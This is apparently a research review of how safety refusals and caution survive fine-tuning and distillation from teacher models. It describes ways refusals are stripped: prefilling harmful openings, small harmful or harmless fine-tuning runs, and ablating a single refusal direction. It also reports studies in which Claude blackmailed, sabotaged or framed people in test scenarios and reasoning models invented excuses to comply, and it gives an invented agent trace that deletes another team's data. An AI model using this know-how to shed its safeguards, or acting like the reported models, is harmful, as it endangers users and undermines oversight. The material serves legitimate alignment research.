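Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models, which have had safety training, with their base models. They used the 7-billion-weight versions of two open models, Llama-2 and Gemma. Aligned models rarely write harmful answers, so the researchers took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a model with disabled safeguards answer them. They then went through each answer and measured, at every token position $k$, how differently the two models would continue from there:

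$$D_k=\sum_a \pi_{\text{aligned}}(a\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(a\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and $a$ ranges over all possible next tokens. $D_k$ is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

In an invented example, the aligned model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.98 at the first position and a complying word 0.02. The base model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at that position, $D_1$, is about 2.84. Twenty tokens later, the aligned model splits its probability 0.90 to 0.10 between two words and the base model splits it 0.88 to 0.12, so the divergence is only about 0.002.

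The real models showed this pattern, with much higher divergence at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had therefore hardly changed how the models continue a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Opening with a few words of refusal, though, makes even a model with no safety training much less likely to give a harmful answer. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who decline to do something don't usually go on to do it. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making a model likely to open with a refusal. The aligned Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions.

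The usual training methods don't push the change beyond the first few tokens of a response. The example refusals written for SFT don't include answers that start out harmful and then stop. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scoring rarely has one to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for SFT and DPO. The base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so the later tokens add very little to the training signal.

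If alignment is shallow, a model should often give harmful answers once it gets past the opening without refusing. When the aligned Llama-2 was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% when it was given the first forty. A little fine-tuning should also be enough to remove refusals, because it only has to change the opening. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on a small set of harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens.

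### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues first tried to make the refusals deeper, using what they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and trains to write the refusal from there:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

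The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to ordinary instructions $x'$ so that it keeps its skills. $k$ was zero half the time, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

With 256 such examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token bad start, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a forty-token one. Llama-2 lost little skill. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But after fine-tuning on harmful examples, the deepened model still gave harmful answers to 55.2% of instructions, compared with 88.9% for the original.

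The other remedy leaves the model alone and changes the loss that people use when they fine-tune it:

$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

This method multiplies each training token's gradient by a weight $w_t=2\sigma\big(\beta_t(\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}-\log\pi_\theta)\big)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. The larger $\beta_t$ is, the faster the weight shrinks. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the weight is 0.12 with $\beta_t=2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.93 with $\beta_t=0.1$, the value used for all later tokens. This keeps the opening of the answer nearly fixed while allowing the rest to change.

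After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% of the time without it. After fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the rates were 3.2% with the loss and 23.4% without it, and the quality of the summaries was almost the same.

However, the second comparison overstates the effect of the new loss, because those runs also used warmup, meaning that the size of the training steps grew over the first ten. On the summaries, ordinary fine-tuning with the same warmup gave 3.8% and the new loss without it gave 23.1%, so nearly all the protection on that task came from warmup. Against harmful examples, warmup alone gave no protection, and the new loss provided most of it.

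A company that sells fine-tuning of its own model could require customers to use such a loss, but it can't impose one on an imitator, who trains a different model and chooses the loss.

Later work confirms that training can suppress unsafe tokens further into a response. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), DPO in ordered stages produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, where shallow alignment has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

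### Harmless fine-tuning

Researchers knew before the per-token measurements that training on harmless data can erode refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful instructions that got a reply with the worst harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

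In the 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause is how answers begin. Aligned models learn to open ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data often start straight with the answer. The model gives these direct openings a very low probability, so training makes its largest changes at the first tokens, where the refusals also are. The timing fits this explanation. On the conversation summaries, harmful answers had reached 22.1% after ten training steps and were only at 25.5% after more than 600. The effect of the gentle start also fits, because it shrinks those early steps.

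*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the loss of refusals with the loss of skill, again using Alpaca. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Training on Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers (%) | MMLU (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
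| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 100 examples, small add-on only | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, small add-on only | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Training on a hundred harmless examples was enough to remove most refusals when all the weights could change. Llama lost about three-quarters of its refusals and just under a third of its exam score above the level expected from guessing. The Alpaca dataset consists of neither exam questions nor refusals, so gaps in the data can't easily explain the whole difference, and refusals seem to be more fragile than skills.

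This asymmetry has limits, though. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to chance on the exam, so the training also destroyed skill. When the researchers trained only a small add-on to the weights, a common method that needs less computation, 100 examples did not damage refusals. With 5,000, Llama lost many refusals and little skill, while Qwen lost little of either. How much a student forgets evidently depends on the model and the training method as well as the data.

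Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them. Inside the fine-tuned Llama, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. After the 100-example training, ten examples of refusals brought harmful answers back to 0%. That may overstate the recovery, because their skill tests used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which wouldn't reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

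Some of the damage may also extend beyond how the model begins its response. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* found that after distillation in the chat format, the student models' internal activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly.

Larger models have this problem too, at least up to 32 billion weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights became substantially more harmful after harmless fine-tuning.

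### Models that reason before they refuse

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that harmless training in mathematics or programming undermines a reasoning model's refusals, even though the model has hundreds of tokens in which to notice that a request is harmful. The reasoning models in the study complied with between 60% and 95% of harmful requests, while the models they were built from complied with under 5%.

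The models still labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them to classify each one. In many traces, the model identified the harm but then produced an excuse for complying, such as an unsupported assumption that the user was a security professional. The roughly 1,000 traces used to train the s1.1 models contained none of the common phrases for such excuses, so those models probably didn't copy them from their teacher model.

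Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested how much reasoning contributes to the decision to refuse. They trained a simple classifier on four models' activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. It predicted whether the model would refuse with a score between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they cut traces off after the first 20% and sampled several answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed with one another. Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it didn't reduce both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones in any model.

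The reasoning matters more in some cases. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked at prompts that a model refused after some reasoning traces and complied with after others. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled by the end of the trace's first sentence, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could have opposite effects, one leading consistently to refusal and the other to compliance. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about safety policies, the decision formed gradually. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, including many that the model always refuses or always complies with, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

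*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) places the weak point at the end of the reasoning trace rather than the start. In several reasoning models with partial safety training, an internal signal for refusing stayed strong through most of the reasoning but dropped sharply at the last few tokens. The weak point may differ between models, but a reasoning trace doesn't guarantee a deep refusal.

Safety training can affect the whole answer when it targets the model's reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) repeated the per-position measurement on a model trained to reason about safety. The model's divergence from the original stayed high throughout its answers on safety data and low on general data. However, Ri and colleagues found that such training commonly makes models refuse more harmless requests. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless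 ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

### What an imitator's data contain

Shallow alignment explains why refusals are so easily lost. An invented data set illustrates why an imitator's training doesn't restore them. An imitator sends a teacher 100,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science. The teacher mistakes 200 of them for dangerous requests and refuses. It answers the other 99,800 and gets 80% right. Useful answers are 1,000 tokens long, and the first five tokens of a refusal make it a refusal. The last row assumes that a cautious and a careless teacher would choose different words at 2% of positions, roughly the share that Tang and Yen found in science answers.

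| | Before selection | After selection for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 79,840 | 79,840 |
| Wrong answers | 19,960 | 0 |
| Refusals | 200 | 0 |
| Tokens that open a refusal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tokens in useful answers | 99.8 million | 79.8 million |
| Positions where caution affects the wording | about 2 million | about 1.6 million |

Keeping only traces with correct answers removes every refusal, so all the remaining traces exercise the skill. If a training step damages the student's algebra, the loss goes up and later steps repair the damage. Damage to the student's refusals doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't repair it.

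Caution in the wording of useful answers survives the same selection. This may partly explain why students in *Imprinting* picked up their teachers' caution, while the students' refusals showed no such pattern. However, those teachers also differed little in how often they refused.

Before selection, the 200 refusals might have had some effect. They account for only one token in 100,000, but a student that has stopped refusing assigns those tokens low probability, so each adds a lot to the loss. Guo and colleagues repaired their models with ten refusals. Yong and Bach got refusal rates above 95% by adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the s1.1 model's training data.

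In both of those cases, however, refusals made up a large share of the training data. When Qi and colleagues (2023) mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca's tens of thousands of examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell only from 31.8% to around 20%. Two hundred refusals among 100,000 traces would be an even smaller share. They might preserve some refusals in a student that already had them, but would probably teach a base model very little.

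A developer therefore can't make copies safer just by having the teacher refuse more often, because the extra refusals would be discarded along with the first 200.

### Would a more deeply aligned teacher help?

Even if a developer makes its model's refusals deep by training it on recovery examples, a student trained on that model's outputs, including its refusals, could still learn shallow ones. Depth shows in how a model continues after starting a harmful answer, and a deeply aligned teacher hardly ever starts one. Its refusals open with "I cannot", just as a shallow teacher's do, so the student can't learn from the text whether its teacher would have recovered. To copy the depth, whoever trains the student would need the teacher's probabilities partway through a harmful answer, which outsiders can seldom get.

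*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that student models became less safe after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The paper suggests that the refusals alone don't convey the policy or reasoning behind them.

DeepSeek-R1's students, which had none of its safety RL, provide similar evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave R1's Qwen student opening sentences from the Llama student's traces, and these sentences led to broadly the same outcomes in both models. The students had probably both inherited from R1 a link between certain openings and refusing. So they learned something about when to refuse, but it depended on a single sentence. The researchers didn't run the test on R1 itself, so its own refusals may have depended on the opening sentence just as much.

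A student has more to imitate if the teacher writes out its safety reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students on such reasoning from seven teachers. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The students' unsafe answers tended to be those whose probabilities had changed least from the original model, which suggests that the old behaviour remained. The problem persisted after RL. Yet for many of the prompts a student had failed, more than half of eight new attempts were safe, so these students had learned to refuse, but not reliably.

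The objection therefore holds for refusals. It is weaker against caution in ordinary work, which a student can learn without seeing a harmful opening. But these studies measured depth only for refusals, so the caution a student inherits could be just as shallow.

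## Can reasoning traces be written so that safety is learned with the skill?

A student model that copies bare refusals learns little beyond how to begin a refusal. Developers have tried writing the reasons for refusing into the reasoning trace, so that the student can imitate the judgement as well as the words. Students trained this way usually refuse more harmful requests, but many lose some skill, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. The methods that best balance safety and skill so far have the student write its own safety training text. They are useful to whoever owns the student, but not to a developer who can influence a copy only through the teacher's outputs.

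### Reasoning about a written policy

The idea goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI taught the models the text of its safety policies and trained them to find and reason about the relevant passages before answering a request.

Pathmanathan and Huang describe how developers make the training data. Developers start with harmful and harmless prompts, each labelled with a risk category such as self-harm or privacy. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the policy for its category, and writes a trace and an answer. The developers then delete the policy, use another model to filter out bad results, and train a student model on the remaining prompts, traces and answers. The student has to produce reasoning about a policy it can't see, so it has to learn the policy. Developers often add a round of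 RL afterwards.

At OpenAI, the model that wrote the traces also trained on them. Pathmanathan and Huang tested something closer to copying. Starting with about 41,000 prompts, they trained Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma students on traces from other models, mostly ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A safer teacher did not always produce a safer student, even when both had the same base model.

Weak teachers also seriously harmed their students' skill. The most capable student, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, lost about half its score on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a model distilled from R1 with only 1.5 billion weights. It probably learned the small teacher's poor reasoning along with its refusals. The student did learn safety and capability from the same text, but that capability was worse than what it already had.

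### Refusals without their reasons

An outsider who collects refusals from a model with hidden traces gets the decisions without the reasoning. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tested what student models learn from such data. The researchers sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its final replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, and o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these. Because many of the training replies weren't plain refusals, the researchers also trained students on the plain refusals alone.

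| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers before training (%) | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| After training on all replies | 13.9 | 21.6 | 8.3 |
| After training on plain refusals only | 5.9 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| School mathematics before training (%) | 70.4 | 60.6 | 92.1 |
| After training on all replies | 62.6 | 53.0 | 87.5 |
| After training on plain refusals only | 61.5 | 55.3 | 87.7 |

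Gemma's 16.6-point rise comes from one run, and the average over several runs was nearer 15. Llama's small rise wasn't statistically significant. Even so, 28,000 demonstrations from a safer model did not make any of the students safer.

A judge model classed a third of o1-mini's replies as "boundary" cases, in which o1-mini engaged carefully with a sensitive subject instead of declining. It might discuss a controversial piece of history or steer a risky role-play somewhere harmless. The o1-mini study found that leaving these replies out of the training data made two of the three students safer than they had been before training. The replies were probably good, but without the reasoning traces, the students had little from which to learn why some alarming prompts got a full answer and others didn't.

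Mathematics scores fell by 4 to 9 points whichever replies the students trained on, so the bad examples don't explain the safety tax.

### Curated safety traces

SafeChain and STAR-1 are public data sets that include reasoning traces. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, covering harmful and harmless prompts. Papers disagree about which teacher model wrote its traces. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-R1, while *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples. A large teacher model wrote its traces by reasoning about safety policies, and another model judged them and picked the best.

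Lee and colleagues trained seven reasoning models on each set, updating only a small add-on to each model's weights. The table shows three of them. "Harmful answers" is an average over three benchmarks of harmful requests, and "reasoning" is an average over four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
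| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| | SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.9 |
| | STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.7 |
| R1's 8B Llama student | None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| | SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| | STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| | SafeChain | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |

STAR-1 improved safety much more than SafeChain did, with a fortieth of the data, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, perhaps partly because of how it selected prompts. SafeChain sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier passed all five. A prompt that the teacher answers safely 60% of the time would be kept only 8% of the time. The data therefore consist mostly of prompts that were easy for the teacher, and include few examples of the hard decisions that a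 student gets wrong.

The safety tax isn't constant either. The smallest Qwen3 model lost 5 points of reasoning to SafeChain, while the 8-billion-weight one gained nearly 3.

### Why another model's style can cost skill

Part of the tax seems to come from training on text that the student would never have written. Teachers differ in how they lay out an argument, how often they backtrack, and what phrases they use. A student that learns to refuse from a teacher's traces also learns these habits, which may interfere with how it solves problems.

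Lee and colleagues make this precise. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the student, before safety training, gives to an answer $y$ to some prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the total probability of the answers that a safety filter would accept, and let $p^{+}(y)=p(y)/\alpha$ be the student's own distribution over those acceptable answers. Then for any target distribution $r$ made up only of acceptable answers,

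$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The left side measures how far the target is from the student's present behaviour. The first term on the right is the unavoidable distance from unsafe to safe behaviour. The second is the extra distance added by a style that isn't the student's, and it is zero only if the targets are the student's own safe answers, in the proportions the student naturally produces them.

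In an invented example, the student complies with a harmful prompt 75% of the time, refuses with an explanation 20% of the time, and refuses curtly 5% of the time. So $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the unavoidable distance is $\log 4\approx 1.39$. Four in five of the student's safe answers include an explanation. A teacher that gives four curt refusals for every explanation adds another 0.83, so the student has to move 60% further to become equally safe.

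Perplexity gives a rough idea of the mismatch in real data. It is effectively the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing from at each position. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 7.35 on STAR-1's text and 1.55 on safety text it had written itself.

Lee and colleagues also swapped safety data between two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and an R1 student with 1.5 billion weights. The R1 student's combined safety score rose by 14 points, but Qwen3's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. When they repeated the swap with models of 7 and 8 billion weights, both models' reasoning scores fell. A teacher of similar size is therefore not always a good match.

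They caution that the distance alone doesn't determine how much skill a student loses, and Qwen3-8B's gains from foreign traces support this.

The mismatch may matter less for copying than these numbers suggest. A student trained on hundreds of thousands of a teacher's solutions has already learned the teacher's style, so that teacher's safety traces would no longer be unfamiliar. R1's students are in roughly this position with SafeChain, whose traces come from R1 or a close relative. Two of the three R1 students that Lee and colleagues tested lost almost no reasoning ability after training on it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models lost 4 to 5 points. But this is weak evidence, because the third R1 student lost 3.6 points and the larger Qwen3 models lost little or nothing. A developer could test the idea directly by adding safety traces to the same teacher's solutions from the start.

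### Students that write their own safety text

Lee and colleagues' own method, ThinkSafe, trains the student on responses it wrote itself. It keeps SafeChain's prompts but discards the answers. For each harmful prompt, the student gets an extra sentence stating that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then writes a trace and a refusal in its own style. For harmless prompts, it answers without the extra sentence. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, which were under 1% for the 8-billion-weight models and 11% to 13% for the smallest R1 student. The student then trains on the rest with the extra sentence deleted.

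When Lee and colleagues left out the extra sentence and just kept the answers that passed SafeChain's five-out-of-five test, Qwen3-8B became no safer. With the sentence, harmful answers fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and the model's reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. The method depends on the student already knowing how to refuse, so Lee and colleagues warn that it may not work on base models. On R1's 8-billion-weight Llama student, which DeepSeek built from a base model, 24.9% of answers were still harmful after ThinkSafe, compared with 14.1% after STAR-1. An outside teacher may help more when the student has had less safety training.

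The traces themselves also matter. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless answers, most student models became less safe. Reasoning skill also suffered, with Qwen3-4B's score falling from 77.2% to 57.8%. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupted the model's reasoning in general, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

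Fu and colleagues go a step further with OPSA, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The frozen copy reads the same prompt with a private instruction $c$, which tells it to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to be helpful if it isn't. Training then reduces

$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

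where $p_\theta$ is the student. Suppose the student opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". The frozen copy, having read that the request is harmful, gives that word a low probability, so the difference at that position is large and training corrects it. In the middle of a calculation the two would choose almost the same words, so training leaves the student's mathematics nearly alone. Ordinary SFT, by contrast, pushes on every token.

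The private instruction has to turn the frozen copy's unsafe answers into safe ones. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one did this. Across three models and three instructions, the rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and the instructions with higher rates always produced safer students.

They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe and SafeChain on five models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, this time training all the weights. These are averages over the five:

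| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning and coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

Safety training with OPSA lowers skill by under half a point on average, compared with 3.5 points for ThinkSafe and 4.5 for SafeChain. But all five models refused more harmless requests than before, and the smallest lost nearly 4 points of skill. OPSA's carefully chosen instruction may account for part of its lead over ThinkSafe.

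How much of the model is trained seems to affect the loss in capability at least as much as the choice between these two methods. When Lee and colleagues used ThinkSafe to train a small add-on to Qwen3-0.6B, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems barely changed (72.5% to 72.4%), but it fell 9 points (79.1% to 69.8%) when Fu and colleagues trained all the weights. Training all the weights also reduced harmful answers on HarmBench much further, to 7.6% compared with 40.4% for the add-on.

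The safety figures in both papers have a weakness. A version of the Llama Guard classifier both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the final models, so some of ThinkSafe's safety gain may come from the models learning what that classifier accepts.

OPSA seems to deepen refusals. Fu and colleagues forced the models to begin their replies with the opening of a harmful answer. Against R1's 8-billion-weight student, this attack succeeded 26.6% of the time before safety training, 8.2% after ThinkSafe and 0.4% after OPSA. The frozen copy also corrects answers that have already started badly, so OPSA probably works much like the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used against shallow alignment. OPSA was less effective against an attacker model that keeps rewriting its request in response to the target's replies. That attack succeeded 20.5% of the time, slightly more often than after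 ThinkSafe.

Neither method transfers anything from one company's model to another's. Everything the student learns about safety was already in it, and its owner has to label the harmful prompts, run the training and accept the extra refusals. An imitator who wants a coding model has no reason to do this. The same problem applies to SafeChain and STAR-1, which require someone to choose to add safety data, and to a further remedy from Pathmanathan and Huang. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and returned the one whose activations least resembled those of the student before its safety training. This cut successful attacks by roughly 30% but made the student somewhat less capable.

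### Reasons for acting well

All these methods teach refusals. The best evidence on whether written reasons help with dispositions comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it had a strong goal and could pursue it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

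Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant passes up the opportunity to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about an AI's role and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still passed up the opportunity every time, but was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were much the same when the data sets were cut to equal size, so the quantity of text doesn't explain the difference.

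An even more effective data set contained no such situations and instead showed the assistant giving careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The most important step in making it was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. Training on the advice also generalised better, according to a broad automated audit of the model's conduct.

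This work gives some hope that a model trained on copied answers would also learn the safety behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues had switched the hidden reasoning off, so the reasons were in the visible answers. An outsider who collects answers would therefore get the reasons even from a company that hides its traces. The model also learned a way of acting rather than a way of declining requests. However, Claude wrote the text for Claude, so the style already matched, and an imitator looking for coding skill would not ask for advice on ethical dilemmas.

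Such training may also generalise poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has these problems even though it controls every stage of Claude's training, so a company that controls only the text that someone else's student model is trained on should expect at least as much trouble.

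### Caution as a step in the work

For caution to survive an imitator's selection, it can be part of the solution, as when an agent checks that it has permission before deleting a file. It makes a great difference how the trace uses the check. Suppose an agent has to restart a job that failed because the disk was full. In one invented trace, the caution is a remark:

> The disk is 97% full. The largest folder is exports_old, with 212 GB, and nothing has written to it since March. Deleting files can cause permanent loss, so it is important to be careful. I'll delete exports_old. The disk is now 61% full, so I can restart the job.

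In the other, the agent's choice depends on what it finds:

> The disk is 97% full. The largest folder is exports_old, at 212 GB, and nothing has written to it since March. Who owns it, and does anything still read it? It belongs to the billing team, and their monthly report read it nine days ago. I don't have permission to remove it. The build cache is 190 GB, belongs to this job and can be rebuilt, so I'll clear that instead. The disk is now 65% full, so I can restart the job.

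An imitator can delete the warning from the first trace with a simple search, and the rest reads just as well. A student model trained on the full text can also learn to ignore the warning, because nothing after it depends on it. If the imitator cuts the check out of the second trace, the agent skips the largest folder for no visible reason. A student model could still train on that, but it would be learning an arbitrary choice. To remove the caution cleanly, the imitator has to either drop the trace, losing a correct solution, or have another model rewrite it.

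The result of the check has to vary across traces. If the agent always finds that it may delete the folder, a student can learn to run the check and then delete the folder whatever the result. Suppose the check allows deletion in 95 of 100 traces. A student that ignores the result and gives deletion a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20 at that decision, while one that uses the result can get close to zero. If the check allows deletion in only half the traces, the average loss from ignoring it rises to 0.69, so training pushes the student harder to use the result. A developer who wants students to act on the results of checks therefore needs plenty of tasks where the check forbids the action.

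Researchers have tested several pieces of this design, and the plain warning does badly. A method called SafePath trains a model on 400 examples to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the trace alone. In Lee and colleagues' runs, it changed the average rate of harmful answers by less than 2.5 points in each of the seven models. Those runs tested refusals, but there is little reason to expect a stock phrase to do more for caution.

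Student models can learn caution from a teacher's correct solutions, as Tang and Yen showed with science answers. But those answers contained no explicit checks, and the students behaved hardly any better when they had tools to misuse. Students can also learn careful actions from a teacher's plans, but the control student in the experiment by Dang and colleagues chose reversible actions even where the task called for deletion. Its teacher's plans contained a single action and no check, so the student couldn't learn from them when deletion was right. The second trace above includes such a check.

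Kutasov and colleagues provide some support for the idea that reasons help an action generalise. They also found that adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety prompts made Claude behave somewhat better in tests where it could act, although none of the training tasks needed the tools. The nearest evidence on whether removing safety reasoning reduces skill is that Qwen3-4B's reasoning score dropped after Lee and colleagues cut the reasoning out of its refusals only, but the drop may have come from mixing two formats. None of these studies trained a student on traces where a check decides the next step and then measured how much removing the checks reduces its skill.

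The design also suits only work in which careless steps have consequences, such as running servers, handling accounts or changing code that other people use. A competition mathematics problem has no files to protect, and checking the algebra teaches accuracy, not care for other people's interests. Putting caution into agentic traces therefore has no influence on an imitator who collects only mathematics traces.

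Even in agentic work, the check helps the student finish its task only if skipping it leads to failure. Both invented agents got the job running again, and the careless one took fewer steps, so RL that scores only whether the job restarts does not reward the student for continuing to check. Checking improves the student's score only if the scoring also penalizes the loss of the billing team's files.

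## Are safety and capability bound together inside a model?

A trace in which a check decides the next step helps a developer only if the student can't easily drop the check while keeping the skill. That depends on how the student stores the check and the skill. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found that refusals can be removed with little loss of skill. They have also found links between refusing and reasoning, but these tend to work against safety, because a model that learns to reason can refuse less as a result. Most of this work is about refusals. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly, provides more evidence about dispositions.

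### Removing refusals along one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt. At every layer and position they took the difference between the two averages:

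$$r=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}}x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}}x(t)$$

where $x(t)$ is the activation on instruction $t$. This gave many candidate directions. The researchers tried each one on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing little else.

To suppress refusals, they removed the part of every activation that lies along this direction. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1,

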